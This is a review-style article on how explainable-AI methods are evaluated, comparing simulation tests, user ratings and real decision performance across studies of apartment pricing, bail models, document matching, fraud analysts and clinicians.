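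The researchers varied how correct the explanations were by shifting the highlighted area so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that mattered, depending on the group. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used.

| Explanation correctness | Prediction accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
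| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a 15-point drop to a 2-point rise. Accuracy barely differed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a threshold below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. However, guessing would score 50%, and people in the 70% group were already within five points of that. Their explanations may have been better than those in the 55% group in ways that this task couldn't detect.

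When given fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Only 12 of them described the right rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since the shapes were abstract and the answers short. If the others had the wrong rule, their predictions could fail without warning on lines that looked different from the ones they had practised on.

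The experiment can't show whether they would also have made worse decisions. The simulated AI was always right, so predicting its answer and finding the true answer were the same task. The experiment tests only whether correct explanations lead to accurate predictions.

### Language models that explain themselves

Feature attributions leave people to work out the model's rule, whereas a language model can generate explanations in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations helped 28 volunteers predict the answers of GPT-4, now an old model. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a modified version. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the modified one whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants made their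 predictions first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

With explanations, people's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each phase had about 700 predictions, so the gain was about 14 correct answers, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence that they could predict GPT-4 rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The average gain was small, but the effect varied by type of question. Accuracy rose by six points when the new question added background facts, and fell by two on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question, and did harm when they contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on its answer. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of such a detail.

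When explanations do help with prediction, they may be supplying facts about the question rather than insight into the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a follow-up that used software as the predictor, found that one model's step-by-step reasoning also helped predict other models, with a gain about three-quarters as large as for the model that wrote it. Facts about the question might well improve a decision, but in a simulation score they would look like a better understanding of the model.

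### When prediction is the goal

Simulating a model is a stand-in only if the real aim is something else. Some rules, such as a points system that a field worker uses without a computer, are meant for people to apply themselves, so the ability to reproduce the output is what matters. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this ability by asking 1,000 people to work out models' outputs and predict the effect of small changes to the input. Participants were less accurate when the model required more operations, which is useful to know when designing such a rule.

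Debugging is another case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments after seeing from their model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. Transparency helped the researchers predict where the model would fail when they were looking for its weaknesses, even though it made participants worse at noticing those failures while pricing apartments.

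An auditor checking a lending model before its release may want to know how it would treat future applicants. But if the auditor can run the model, they can test such cases directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, concede this about their own test, in which AI agents predict whether editing a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Tools for reading the model's internal activity didn't improve the agents' predictions, though similar tools had helped in earlier exercises to find behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. Natural behaviour may just be harder to explain than planted behaviour. Still, it would be risky to assume that a tool is useless for auditing because it fails a prediction test.

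### Is prediction a minimal requirement?

Baer and colleagues defend simulation, the ability to predict a model's output, as a minimal requirement for useful explanations. On this view, failing a simulation test suggests that an explanation won't be useful, even though passing proves little about whether it helps with decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues disagree, arguing that people rarely need to predict a model's output in real work, so being able to do so is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help with decisions.

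The apartment experiments support Amarasinghe and colleagues' doubt that users need to be able to predict the model. People with the two-feature black box predicted the model less well than people who saw its internals, yet in the fourth experiment they did better on the apartments it overpriced. As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note, people can correct a model's mistake without understanding why it happened. They only have to notice that the price is wrong.

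The black-box group had no explanation that could fail a simulation test, so this result isn't quite a counterexample to the claim about explanations. The warning message comes closer. It said the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and it improved people's estimates without describing how the model worked. It probably wouldn't have helped them predict the model, and might have made their predictions worse. In the earlier experiments, people with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would give such apartments lower prices, and a reminder of the odd layout could have strengthened that mistaken belief. But the researchers didn't measure prediction in this experiment, and one could object that a message about the apartment isn't an explanation of the model. The nutrition study did use real explanations, and it also counts slightly against the claim.

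The minimal requirement is most convincing under the conditions where Baer and colleagues tested it. Their participants knew nothing about the wavy lines, so the explanations could help only by teaching them the AI's rule. A doctor or a house buyer has information that the model lacks, and an explanation can help by drawing their attention to a relevant fact about the case. A poor simulation score is weak evidence against an explanation meant to help in this way.

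## Why ratings of explanations differ from performance

Someone who rates an explanation 4 out of 5 is reporting an opinion, which can't be marked right or wrong like an answer on a simulation test. That opinion can depend on things that have little to do with whether the explanation helps them decide.

### Four questions that studies often merge

Self-reports cover at least four questions: whether people like the explanation, whether they trust the AI, whether they feel they understand it, and whether they are confident in their own answer. The answers can easily differ. If an ingredient list shows someone that the AI has mistaken beets for bacon, they may find the list tedious, understand the AI better, trust it less and feel surer of their own answer. The explanation exposed the AI's mistake, but it would look like a failure in a study that recorded only liking or trust.

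*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate two statements about heatmaps of an image classifier's decisions. One was that the explanation "provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision", and the other was that the student trusted the classification because of it. If a heatmap shows that the model relied on the background rather than the object, a careful student should rate it high for information and low for trust. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) collects separate ratings of understanding, usefulness, ease of use, intention to use and trust, alongside a scored test of understanding.

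None of these questions is about how much the explanation improved someone's decisions. People would struggle to answer such a question anyway, because they never see what they would have decided without the explanation and often don't learn whether their actual decisions were right. They have to judge from their experience of using the explanation.

### What a rating can depend on

Sometimes any explanation is enough to raise ratings. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 people, participants trusted a system more when it gave explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language, and trust didn't differ significantly between the three formats. All three may have been useful, so the result doesn't prove that people will accept any explanation.

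Explanations with no content, which researchers call "placebic" after placebos, are a better test. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations raised trust in a nutrition app about as much as real ones did. But the effect isn't dependable. Shymanski, Brue and Sen expected placebic explanations to be more satisfying than none and found no such difference. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people were less satisfied with causal explanations than with no explanation.

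The style of an explanation also affects its ratings. In the nutrition experiments, people preferred the kind that took less effort when they had to study the explanations, and the other kind when they could ignore them. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) cites a study in which long, strongly confident explanations were more persuasive. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a familiar style or an attractive image may also raise ratings.

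Ratings can also depend on whether an explanation agrees with what people already believe. This is probably the most worrying possibility, because an explanation is most valuable when it reveals something about the model that its users didn't expect.

### An explanation that hid race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used people's prior beliefs to win their trust in a model they would otherwise have rejected. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail time and missed court dates.

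The researchers also wrote three sets of if-then rules to explain the model. Each set gave the same output as the model in 97% to 99% of test cases. This rate of agreement is a functional metric called fidelity. Rules can have high fidelity without mentioning race if they use other features that are correlated with it. If two features always have the same value and the model uses only one of them, a rule that names the wrong one still has perfect fidelity.

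Forty-one of the students then saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

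Each group had only about ten people, so the gap between 70% and 88% amounts to about two students. The jump from 10% to 70% is unlikely to be due to chance, and the students' comments also mostly concerned race and gender. A team that chose the explanation with the highest trust rating would have chosen one that hid what these students most wanted to know.

The study didn't score any decisions about defendants, so it can't show that the misled students would have made worse ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani also base their claim that the model is untrustworthy on self-reports, from students who saw its workings and said they didn't trust it. The misled students seem to have judged sensibly given what they saw, but the explanation controlled what they saw, and asking them more carefully about their trust wouldn't have fixed that.

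### Highlights that felt helpful

In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) scored people's decisions. They were interested in jobs such as choosing a reviewer for a scientific paper from a shortlist drawn up by software. Their stand-in task gave 271 online participants a short news summary and three minutes to pick which of three articles it came from. Each article came with a language model's score for how closely it matched the summary. On the 12 hard questions, all three articles covered the same topic, and the right article had the highest score only a third of the time.

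A control group saw only the scores. The other groups also saw highlighted text in the articles, from one of four sources:

- SHAP marked the words that had raised or lowered the model's score.
- BERTSum, a summarizing program, marked three key sentences.
- Two methods built for this task marked the sentences that most resembled each sentence of the summary, one by shared wording and the other by meaning.

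On the hard questions, the control group answered 46.6% correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.2% with SHAP highlights and 36.7% with BERTSum highlights, and rose to 58.6% with highlights from the method that matched sentences by meaning. Matching by shared wording also raised accuracy. Yet in each of the four highlight groups, most participants said the highlights were helpful.

One question suggests how people could feel helped while doing worse. The summary described a volcanic eruption in Chile, and the detail that set the right article apart was that river levels had risen. Neither SHAP nor BERTSum clearly highlighted it. Participants would have seen plenty of highlighted text about the eruption, with no sign that the highlights missed the deciding sentence. People with SHAP also answered faster than the control group, which may have felt like help.

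Answers to more specific questions matched performance somewhat better. When the researchers asked which information had been most helpful, most people with the task-specific methods named the highlights, while people with SHAP had no clear favourite. The SHAP group was also the most likely to say there were too many highlights. But most people with BERTSum also named the highlights as most helpful, even though they were slower and less accurate than people who had none. The answers to this question therefore indicated a problem with SHAP but not with BERTSum, the other harmful method.

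The study also shows how easy it is to confuse the four questions. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), Chen and Talwalkar, two of the researchers, write that the explanations made users more confident. Their evidence is that most participants believed the highlights were helpful, but a person can find a highlight helpful and still be unsure of the answer.

### Five methods on text and tables

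Hase and Bansal collected ratings alongside their before-and-after simulation tests, so they could check whether highly rated explanations also improved participants' predictions. They ran 39 tests with 32 undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

Besides LIME, the study tested three other methods and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer, the prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method shows small edits that would change the answer. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did".

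| Method | Rating, text | Gain, text | Rating, table | Gain, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

The gains are in percentage points of prediction accuracy, with forward and counterfactual tests combined. Only LIME's gain on the table data was clearly above zero. LIME had the highest rating there, so picking the top-rated method would have worked well. But the composite had the second-highest rating and barely improved prediction. On text, LIME again had the highest rating, with a gain of about one point.

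The rank correlation between ratings and gains is 0.4 for text and 0.3 for the table, where 1 would mean the two orders matched and 0 that they were unrelated. With five methods, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance. The gains also have margins of error of roughly 9 to 13 points either way, so their true order is unknown. The comparison therefore can't establish whether ratings rank explanations well or badly.

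Hase and Bansal also tested whether people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the model's answer to the matching counterfactual question. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with an estimated change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data. They found no evidence of a link, but say explicitly that they haven't shown there is none. A link at the top of those ranges would be useful, since five points for each step on the scale adds up to about 15 points between ratings of 3 and 6. The analysis also looked at whether the answer was correct, not whether the explanation had improved it, so participants who would have been right anyway counted the same as those who needed the help.

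In the wavy-line experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which suggests that ratings and performance may be linked only in favourable conditions.

### Three saliency maps and three verdicts

Kares and colleagues compared ratings, user tasks and functional metrics in one experiment. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology and saw one of three kinds of saliency map, an image that marks the parts of a photograph that influenced a classifier. For each of 12 classes of object, they estimated how accurate the classifier was and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

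| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Functional metrics on which it scored best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

People estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, while Guided Backpropagation scored best on most of the functional metrics. Satisfaction ratings didn't favour any of the three methods. This is more informative than most null results, because the confidence intervals rule out a satisfaction gap of more than about a third of a point between Grad-CAM and either of the others. A team relying on ratings would have had no guidance on which map to choose.

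Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may come partly from presentation. Its maps were overlaid on a clearly visible photograph, while the Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them, although the original appeared just above. The tasks were also about the classifier, so participants didn't make decisions of their own.

After reading the instructions and working through two examples, 96% of participants in this study also agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. They then got 37% to 40% of their predictions about photographs wrong, compared with about half expected from guessing.

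### Ranking explanations and identifying good users

Critics of ratings make two claims that need different evidence. One is that ratings fail to show which explanation is better. The other is that they fail to show which users are performing well. Invented numbers show how one can be true without the other:

| Explanation | Stronger users | Weaker users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% correct, rating 5 | 60% correct, rating 3 | 70% correct, rating 4 |
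| B | 70% correct, rating 5 | 50% correct, rating 3 | 60% correct, rating 4 |

Within each row, the ratings perfectly separate stronger users from weaker ones. But the average ratings are identical, even though people do ten points better with A. This could happen if people who had never seen the alternative judged an explanation by how well they had expected to do.

Researchers need to compare many explanations to test whether those with higher ratings also lead to better performance. Adding participants makes each comparison more precise, but a study of three saliency maps still has only three explanations to rank. Testing whether people who rate an explanation higher also perform better with it requires many people using the same explanation.

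Two experiments with placebic explanations bear on both claims. In the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues taught online participants two tactics through practice puzzles and then tested them without help. One group saw useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Another saw empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw none. The score rewarded speed and few mistakes:

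**score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)**

Test scores averaged 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Scores were significantly higher after useful explanations than after empty ones, but not significantly higher than after none. Satisfaction and perceived explanatory power didn't differ significantly between the groups, and people rated the useful explanations slightly lower for explanatory power.

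This is weak evidence that ratings can't be used to tell the two kinds apart. Only about 30 people per group answered the survey, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also discarded 163 of 371 test attempts for being unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. This may have removed the people who had learned least, possibly in unequal numbers across groups.

Their follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, is more convincing. Shymanski et al. asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their Social Security pensions to receive the most money over their lifetimes. On the test, people's choices were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none. The researchers tested directly for equivalence and found that satisfaction with the AI was the same for useful and empty explanations to within half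 a point on a seven-point scale. For ratings of explanatory power, they could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. The study therefore gives good evidence that satisfaction ratings fail to rank useful explanations above empty ones, but it is uncertain whether ratings of explanatory power also fail.

Some ratings did correlate modestly with individual performance. People who felt the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.39), as did people who found the explanations more powerful (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). Ratings of how well the practice had prepared people accounted for about 15% of the variation in their errors, which is far too little for deciding who needs more training.

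Part of this link probably comes from feedback. Participants saw their error and bonus after every test question and filled in the survey after the test, so those who had earned several bonuses had good reason to agree that the practice prepared them. A doctor or loan officer may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, or never learn, so their ratings might reflect their performance less closely. Both experiments also tested people after removing the explanations, so they measured learning rather than decisions made with an AI's help.

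### The case for asking people anyway

The best defence of ratings is that an explanation can't help anyone who refuses to use the tool. Kim and colleagues point to research on hiring in which recruiters were more reluctant to adopt algorithmic assessments because they didn't understand them. If people use a tool for a share *u* of their decisions, and it raises accuracy on those decisions by *g* points, the average improvement across all decisions is *u* × *g*. A ten-point gain on 30% of decisions therefore adds 3 points overall, less than the 3.6 points from a four-point gain on 90% of decisions.

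Ratings may indicate how much people will use explanations, but they are poor evidence of how much the explanations will improve performance, and the effect can be negative. SHAP highlights lowered accuracy on hard questions by 11 points, so wider adoption would have done more harm. A stated intention to use a tool is only indirect evidence even of use. Once the tool is running, its owner can count how often people open the explanations.

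Satisfaction can also be a goal in its own right. The 2020 review of decision support treats satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness as separate purposes an explanation might serve. Enjoying the choice is a large part of a film recommender's purpose, and a satisfaction rating measures that directly. Someone refused a loan may have no further decision to make but still want a reason they can understand.

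This argument works less well for trust. More trust is good only if the model deserves it, and the law students' trust in the bail model rose because an explanation had concealed its flaws. Even a rejected loan applicant presumably wants the reason to be true as well as satisfying, and they can't tell whether it is true from the explanation alone.

### What ratings can support

People are well placed to report their own experience. If they say there are too many highlights or they couldn't follow a rule, designers should take that seriously, and they can learn this much more easily from a questionnaire than from a full trial. Ratings are also good evidence of which of two displays people would rather use, provided they have tried both on the same task.

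A study can also report that people *felt* they understood a model, as long as it doesn't claim that they did. Shymanski et al. cite a review by Lopes and colleagues which suggests that satisfaction ratings are more informative when they come from experts. Shymanski et al. did not choose participants for their expertise in either of their two experiments, so their results may understate how informative experts' ratings are.

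Confidence is the easiest self-report to check, because each rating applies to an answer that is right or wrong. Researchers can check whether people are right more often when they feel sure, and whether an explanation makes them surer without making them more accurate. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations had roughly that effect. This check requires scored answers, so it can supplement a performance test but not replace one.

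## Explanations tested on fraud analysts' real work

Most participants in the experiments so far judged meals, priced apartments or matched summaries to articles only because a researcher had asked them to. Two studies of payment fraud instead tested professionals on their everyday work. Both used the same three analysts, transactions from the same online retailer and the same three kinds of explanation. The first reported that analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the model's score alone, while the second found no benefit.

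The retailer's model gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves transactions below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, along with a few that trigger special rules, so they mostly see cases where the score is inconclusive. They check details like the addresses, the items and the card's history before deciding.

Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. All three methods were feature attributions: LIME and two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP.

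### The first study and its apparent gain

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts past transactions with known outcomes, selected so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. They could approve or decline each transaction.

| What analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate sales declined | Average time |
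|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |

The model's score made analysts faster but 11 points less accurate, and explanations recovered about two-thirds of that loss. Analysts were most accurate without the model, as the first row shows. A company that compared only the last four rows would miss this and conclude that explanations help.

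The gain from explanations was also uncertain. Jesus and colleagues write that all three methods improved on the score alone, but that the improvement was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later overstate this result by calling the increase significant. The three explanation groups combined were right about 58% of the time, seven percentage points more than with the score alone, with a margin of error of roughly eight points.

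After each explanation, the analysts rated whether it had helped them decide faster and whether it was useful. They rated LIME lowest for speed, and they were in fact slowest with it. Jesus and colleagues suspect that LIME's repetitive explanations put the analysts off. LIME drew on only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations.

### Percent dollar regret

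Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team that included four of the original researchers, redesigned the experiment to resemble the analysts' real work more closely. They kept the actual fraud rate among reviewed transactions, 15%, and used 500 transactions for each condition. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can in the live system. The researchers assumed the colleague would decide correctly and added ten minutes to the decision time.

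They also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret as the main measure of correctness. Percent dollar regret is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. Accuracy counts a wrongly declined $20 sale and an undetected $2,000 fraud as one mistake each, but the retailer loses far more from the fraud.

To calculate it, the researchers had to put a price on each kind of mistake:

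- **Declining a legitimate sale** costs 0.8 times its value. The customer has an assumed 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back, and their future business is worth three times the current sale (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8).
- **Approving a fraud** costs three times its value. The retailer loses the item, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud or penalties from card processors.

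A legitimate sale is worth four times its value in all, once for the sale itself and three times for future business. With these figures:

**regret = (0.8 × legitimate sales declined + 3 × fraud approved) ÷ (4 × all legitimate sales)**

Every quantity in the formula is in dollars. The published version weights fraud at −3 because fraud is a loss, but a loss has to increase regret, so the weight is +3 here.

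Suppose two analysts review the same four transactions:

| Transaction | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, $100 | Approves | Declines, losing $80 |
| Legitimate, $100 | Approves | Declines, losing $80 |
| Legitimate, $300 | Approves | Approves |
| Fraud, $100 | Approves, losing $300 | Declines |
| **Accuracy** | 75% | 50% |
| **Regret** | $300 ÷ $2,000 = 15% | $160 ÷ $2,000 = 8% |

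Analyst A makes fewer mistakes, but they cost the retailer almost twice as much. At these prices, one missed fraud costs as much as 3.75 wrongly declined sales of the same size.

The prices are partly guesswork. According to the longer version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues based the value of future business on how often customers returned, but they couldn't estimate how many declined customers abandon a purchase, so they assumed half. They settled the figures after the experiment, so they repeated the analysis with a range of other values to check whether the conclusion depended on them. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between any of the conditions.

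### No gain under realistic conditions

The last column of this table shows how often analysts gave the highest of five confidence ratings, "I'm sure".

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Regret | Average time | "I'm sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 12% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 24% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 27% |
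| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 33% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 36% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s | Similar to score alone |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 s | Similar to score alone |

None of the three real explanations significantly changed accuracy or regret compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter, and both differences were significant. The experiment itself may account for some of the extra time, because at least one analyst double-checked the explanations against the data, which they might not do on a busy day.

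Analysts were significantly more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and they rated the available information more highly with all three explanation methods. Escalation rates offer a check on these ratings, because analysts who are really more certain should pass fewer cases to a senior colleague. They escalated 2.2% of transactions with the score alone and between 2.6% and 3.2% with explanations, so the extra confidence didn't show up in their behaviour.

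LIME had the highest accuracy and the most "I'm sure" answers, but also the highest regret. A team that chose by accuracy or confidence would have picked the method that lost the most money in this sample. However, the differences in accuracy and regret could easily be chance. If every transaction had been worth the same amount, LIME's error rates would have given a regret of about 9.7%. Much of its poor result therefore comes from the size of the transactions that analysts got wrong, and another sample might not repeat it.

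Comparing the first two rows gives better evidence that accuracy can mislead. Adding the score raised accuracy by almost six points, a significant gain, but reduced regret by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. Analysts with the score caught no more fraud. Their improvement came mostly from declining fewer legitimate sales, which is a less expensive mistake than missing fraud.

Accuracy is an especially poor guide when one outcome is rare. Someone who approved every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If frauds and legitimate sales were of similar size, that person's regret would have been about 13%, worse than the analysts' in any condition. Decision accuracy is closer to the goal than a trust rating or a simulation score, but it can still be a misleading stand-in when some errors cost more than others.

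### What the sham explanations add

The last two rows of the table are controls. In one, the explanation listed features picked at random from those the model used. In the other, it listed facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. If real explanations had improved decisions, these controls would have helped show whether the improvement came from the explanations' content or from analysts thinking harder when given any list of reasons.

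Since the real explanations did not improve decisions, the sham ones are mainly useful for interpreting the ratings. The analysts were less confident with both sham explanations than with the real ones, and they rated the information as much poorer than with real explanations or none. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, unlike the participants in the pension experiment, who were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations. But regret was about the same with real and sham explanations. The ratings seem to have measured how sensible an explanation looked, which made no detectable difference to how well the analysts decided.

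Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the error rates with sham explanations as similar to those in the other conditions, but analysts caught 30% of frauds when shown irrelevant features, compared with 49% when shown the score alone. They also caught a smaller share with every other kind of explanation, real or sham, than with the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so these figures are imprecise, but the pattern is worrying enough to deserve a larger test.

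The order of the conditions, rather than the explanations, may be to blame. The analysts started with the data alone and ended with the sham explanations. They approved 72% of transactions at first, 81% with the score and about 86% in the last two conditions. They may simply have become more willing to approve as the experiment went on. The order could also explain why SHAP slowed analysts down more than the random features did. SHAP was the first explanation they saw, and by the end they had had time to learn to ignore explanations.

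### Why the two studies disagree

The second study found no gain in plain accuracy either, so the new measure does not explain the reversal. Something else about the experiment must have changed the result, or the reversal was due to chance.

The more realistic fraud rate may help explain the reversal, but only if it changed how analysts behaved. If the error rates from the first study had stayed the same with 15% fraud, accuracy would have been about 72% with the score and 78% to 81% with explanations, so explanations would still have improved accuracy. In the first study, analysts approved roughly three-quarters of the transactions when half were fraudulent, perhaps because they expected the rate they saw at work. The option to escalate may also have mattered, because it let analysts avoid the hardest decisions. They also had more experience with the explanations by the second study.

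Chance could account for much of the disagreement between the two studies. In the second study, the three explanation groups together were 0.2 points less accurate than the group with only the score, with a margin of error of about four points. A true gain of three points would be consistent with both studies. Amarasinghe and colleagues take the contrast to show that small design choices can change a conclusion. That may be right, but they changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the reversal to any one of them.

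The second study is still the better guide to whether this retailer should show its analysts these explanations. It was larger and closer to the real job, and Chen and Talwalkar report that a test with software in place of analysts was consistent with its negative result. It had only three participants, but they were all the analysts available for this work, so the small number matters less for the retailer. The main results also held after the researchers allowed for differences between the three. But three people can't show how analysts elsewhere would respond, especially less experienced ones who might have more to learn from an explanation.

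The cases may also have been unfavourable to explanations. Analysts reviewed transactions that the model couldn't classify with confidence, and explaining an uncertain score may add little for an expert who has already noticed the same warning signs. In interviews, the analysts asked instead for evidence of how reliable an explanation had been on past transactions, and for a screen that showed the important details together without scrolling. They also said that they get regular feedback on their mistakes at work, which the experiment didn't provide. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better.

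### Recent studies with clinicians

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test explanations on medical professionals. These studies vary in how closely they resemble clinical work, and their results are more mixed than those of the fraud studies.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest parallel to the fraud result. Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation added. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model considered similar. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not significant. Confidence rose slightly but significantly with explanations, while trust in the model did not.

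Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's error fell by 7.1 days when explanations were added, and another's rose by 4.6. Here the ratings were informative, because the people who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). This is the strongest evidence so far that users can tell whether an explanation is helping them, but with ten people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. One exception was the participant whose error rose the most, who wrote that it was "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the age.

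The task was also less realistic than it sounds, because sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it, and nobody had trained them to judge it by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most of them would have done better by copying its estimates.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 short cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, which gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those with the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than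 those with the list. The groups with AI help rated it about equally useful, so a hospital that relied on these ratings would have had no reason to choose the step-by-step format.

Part of the benefit may come from better advice rather than better explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison excludes many cases where the format could have mattered, so it weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. The cases also came from a medical journal's quiz, not from radiologists' normal work.

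Professionals sometimes prefer the form of AI help that improves their accuracy less. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings from a German clinic. The scorers saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or afterwards as a check on their own work, and either with or without explanations. When used as a check, AI with explanations led to about 30% better detection of individual awakenings than AI without them. Checking afterwards also gave more accurate total counts than having help from the start, but most scorers preferred help from the start, which was faster.

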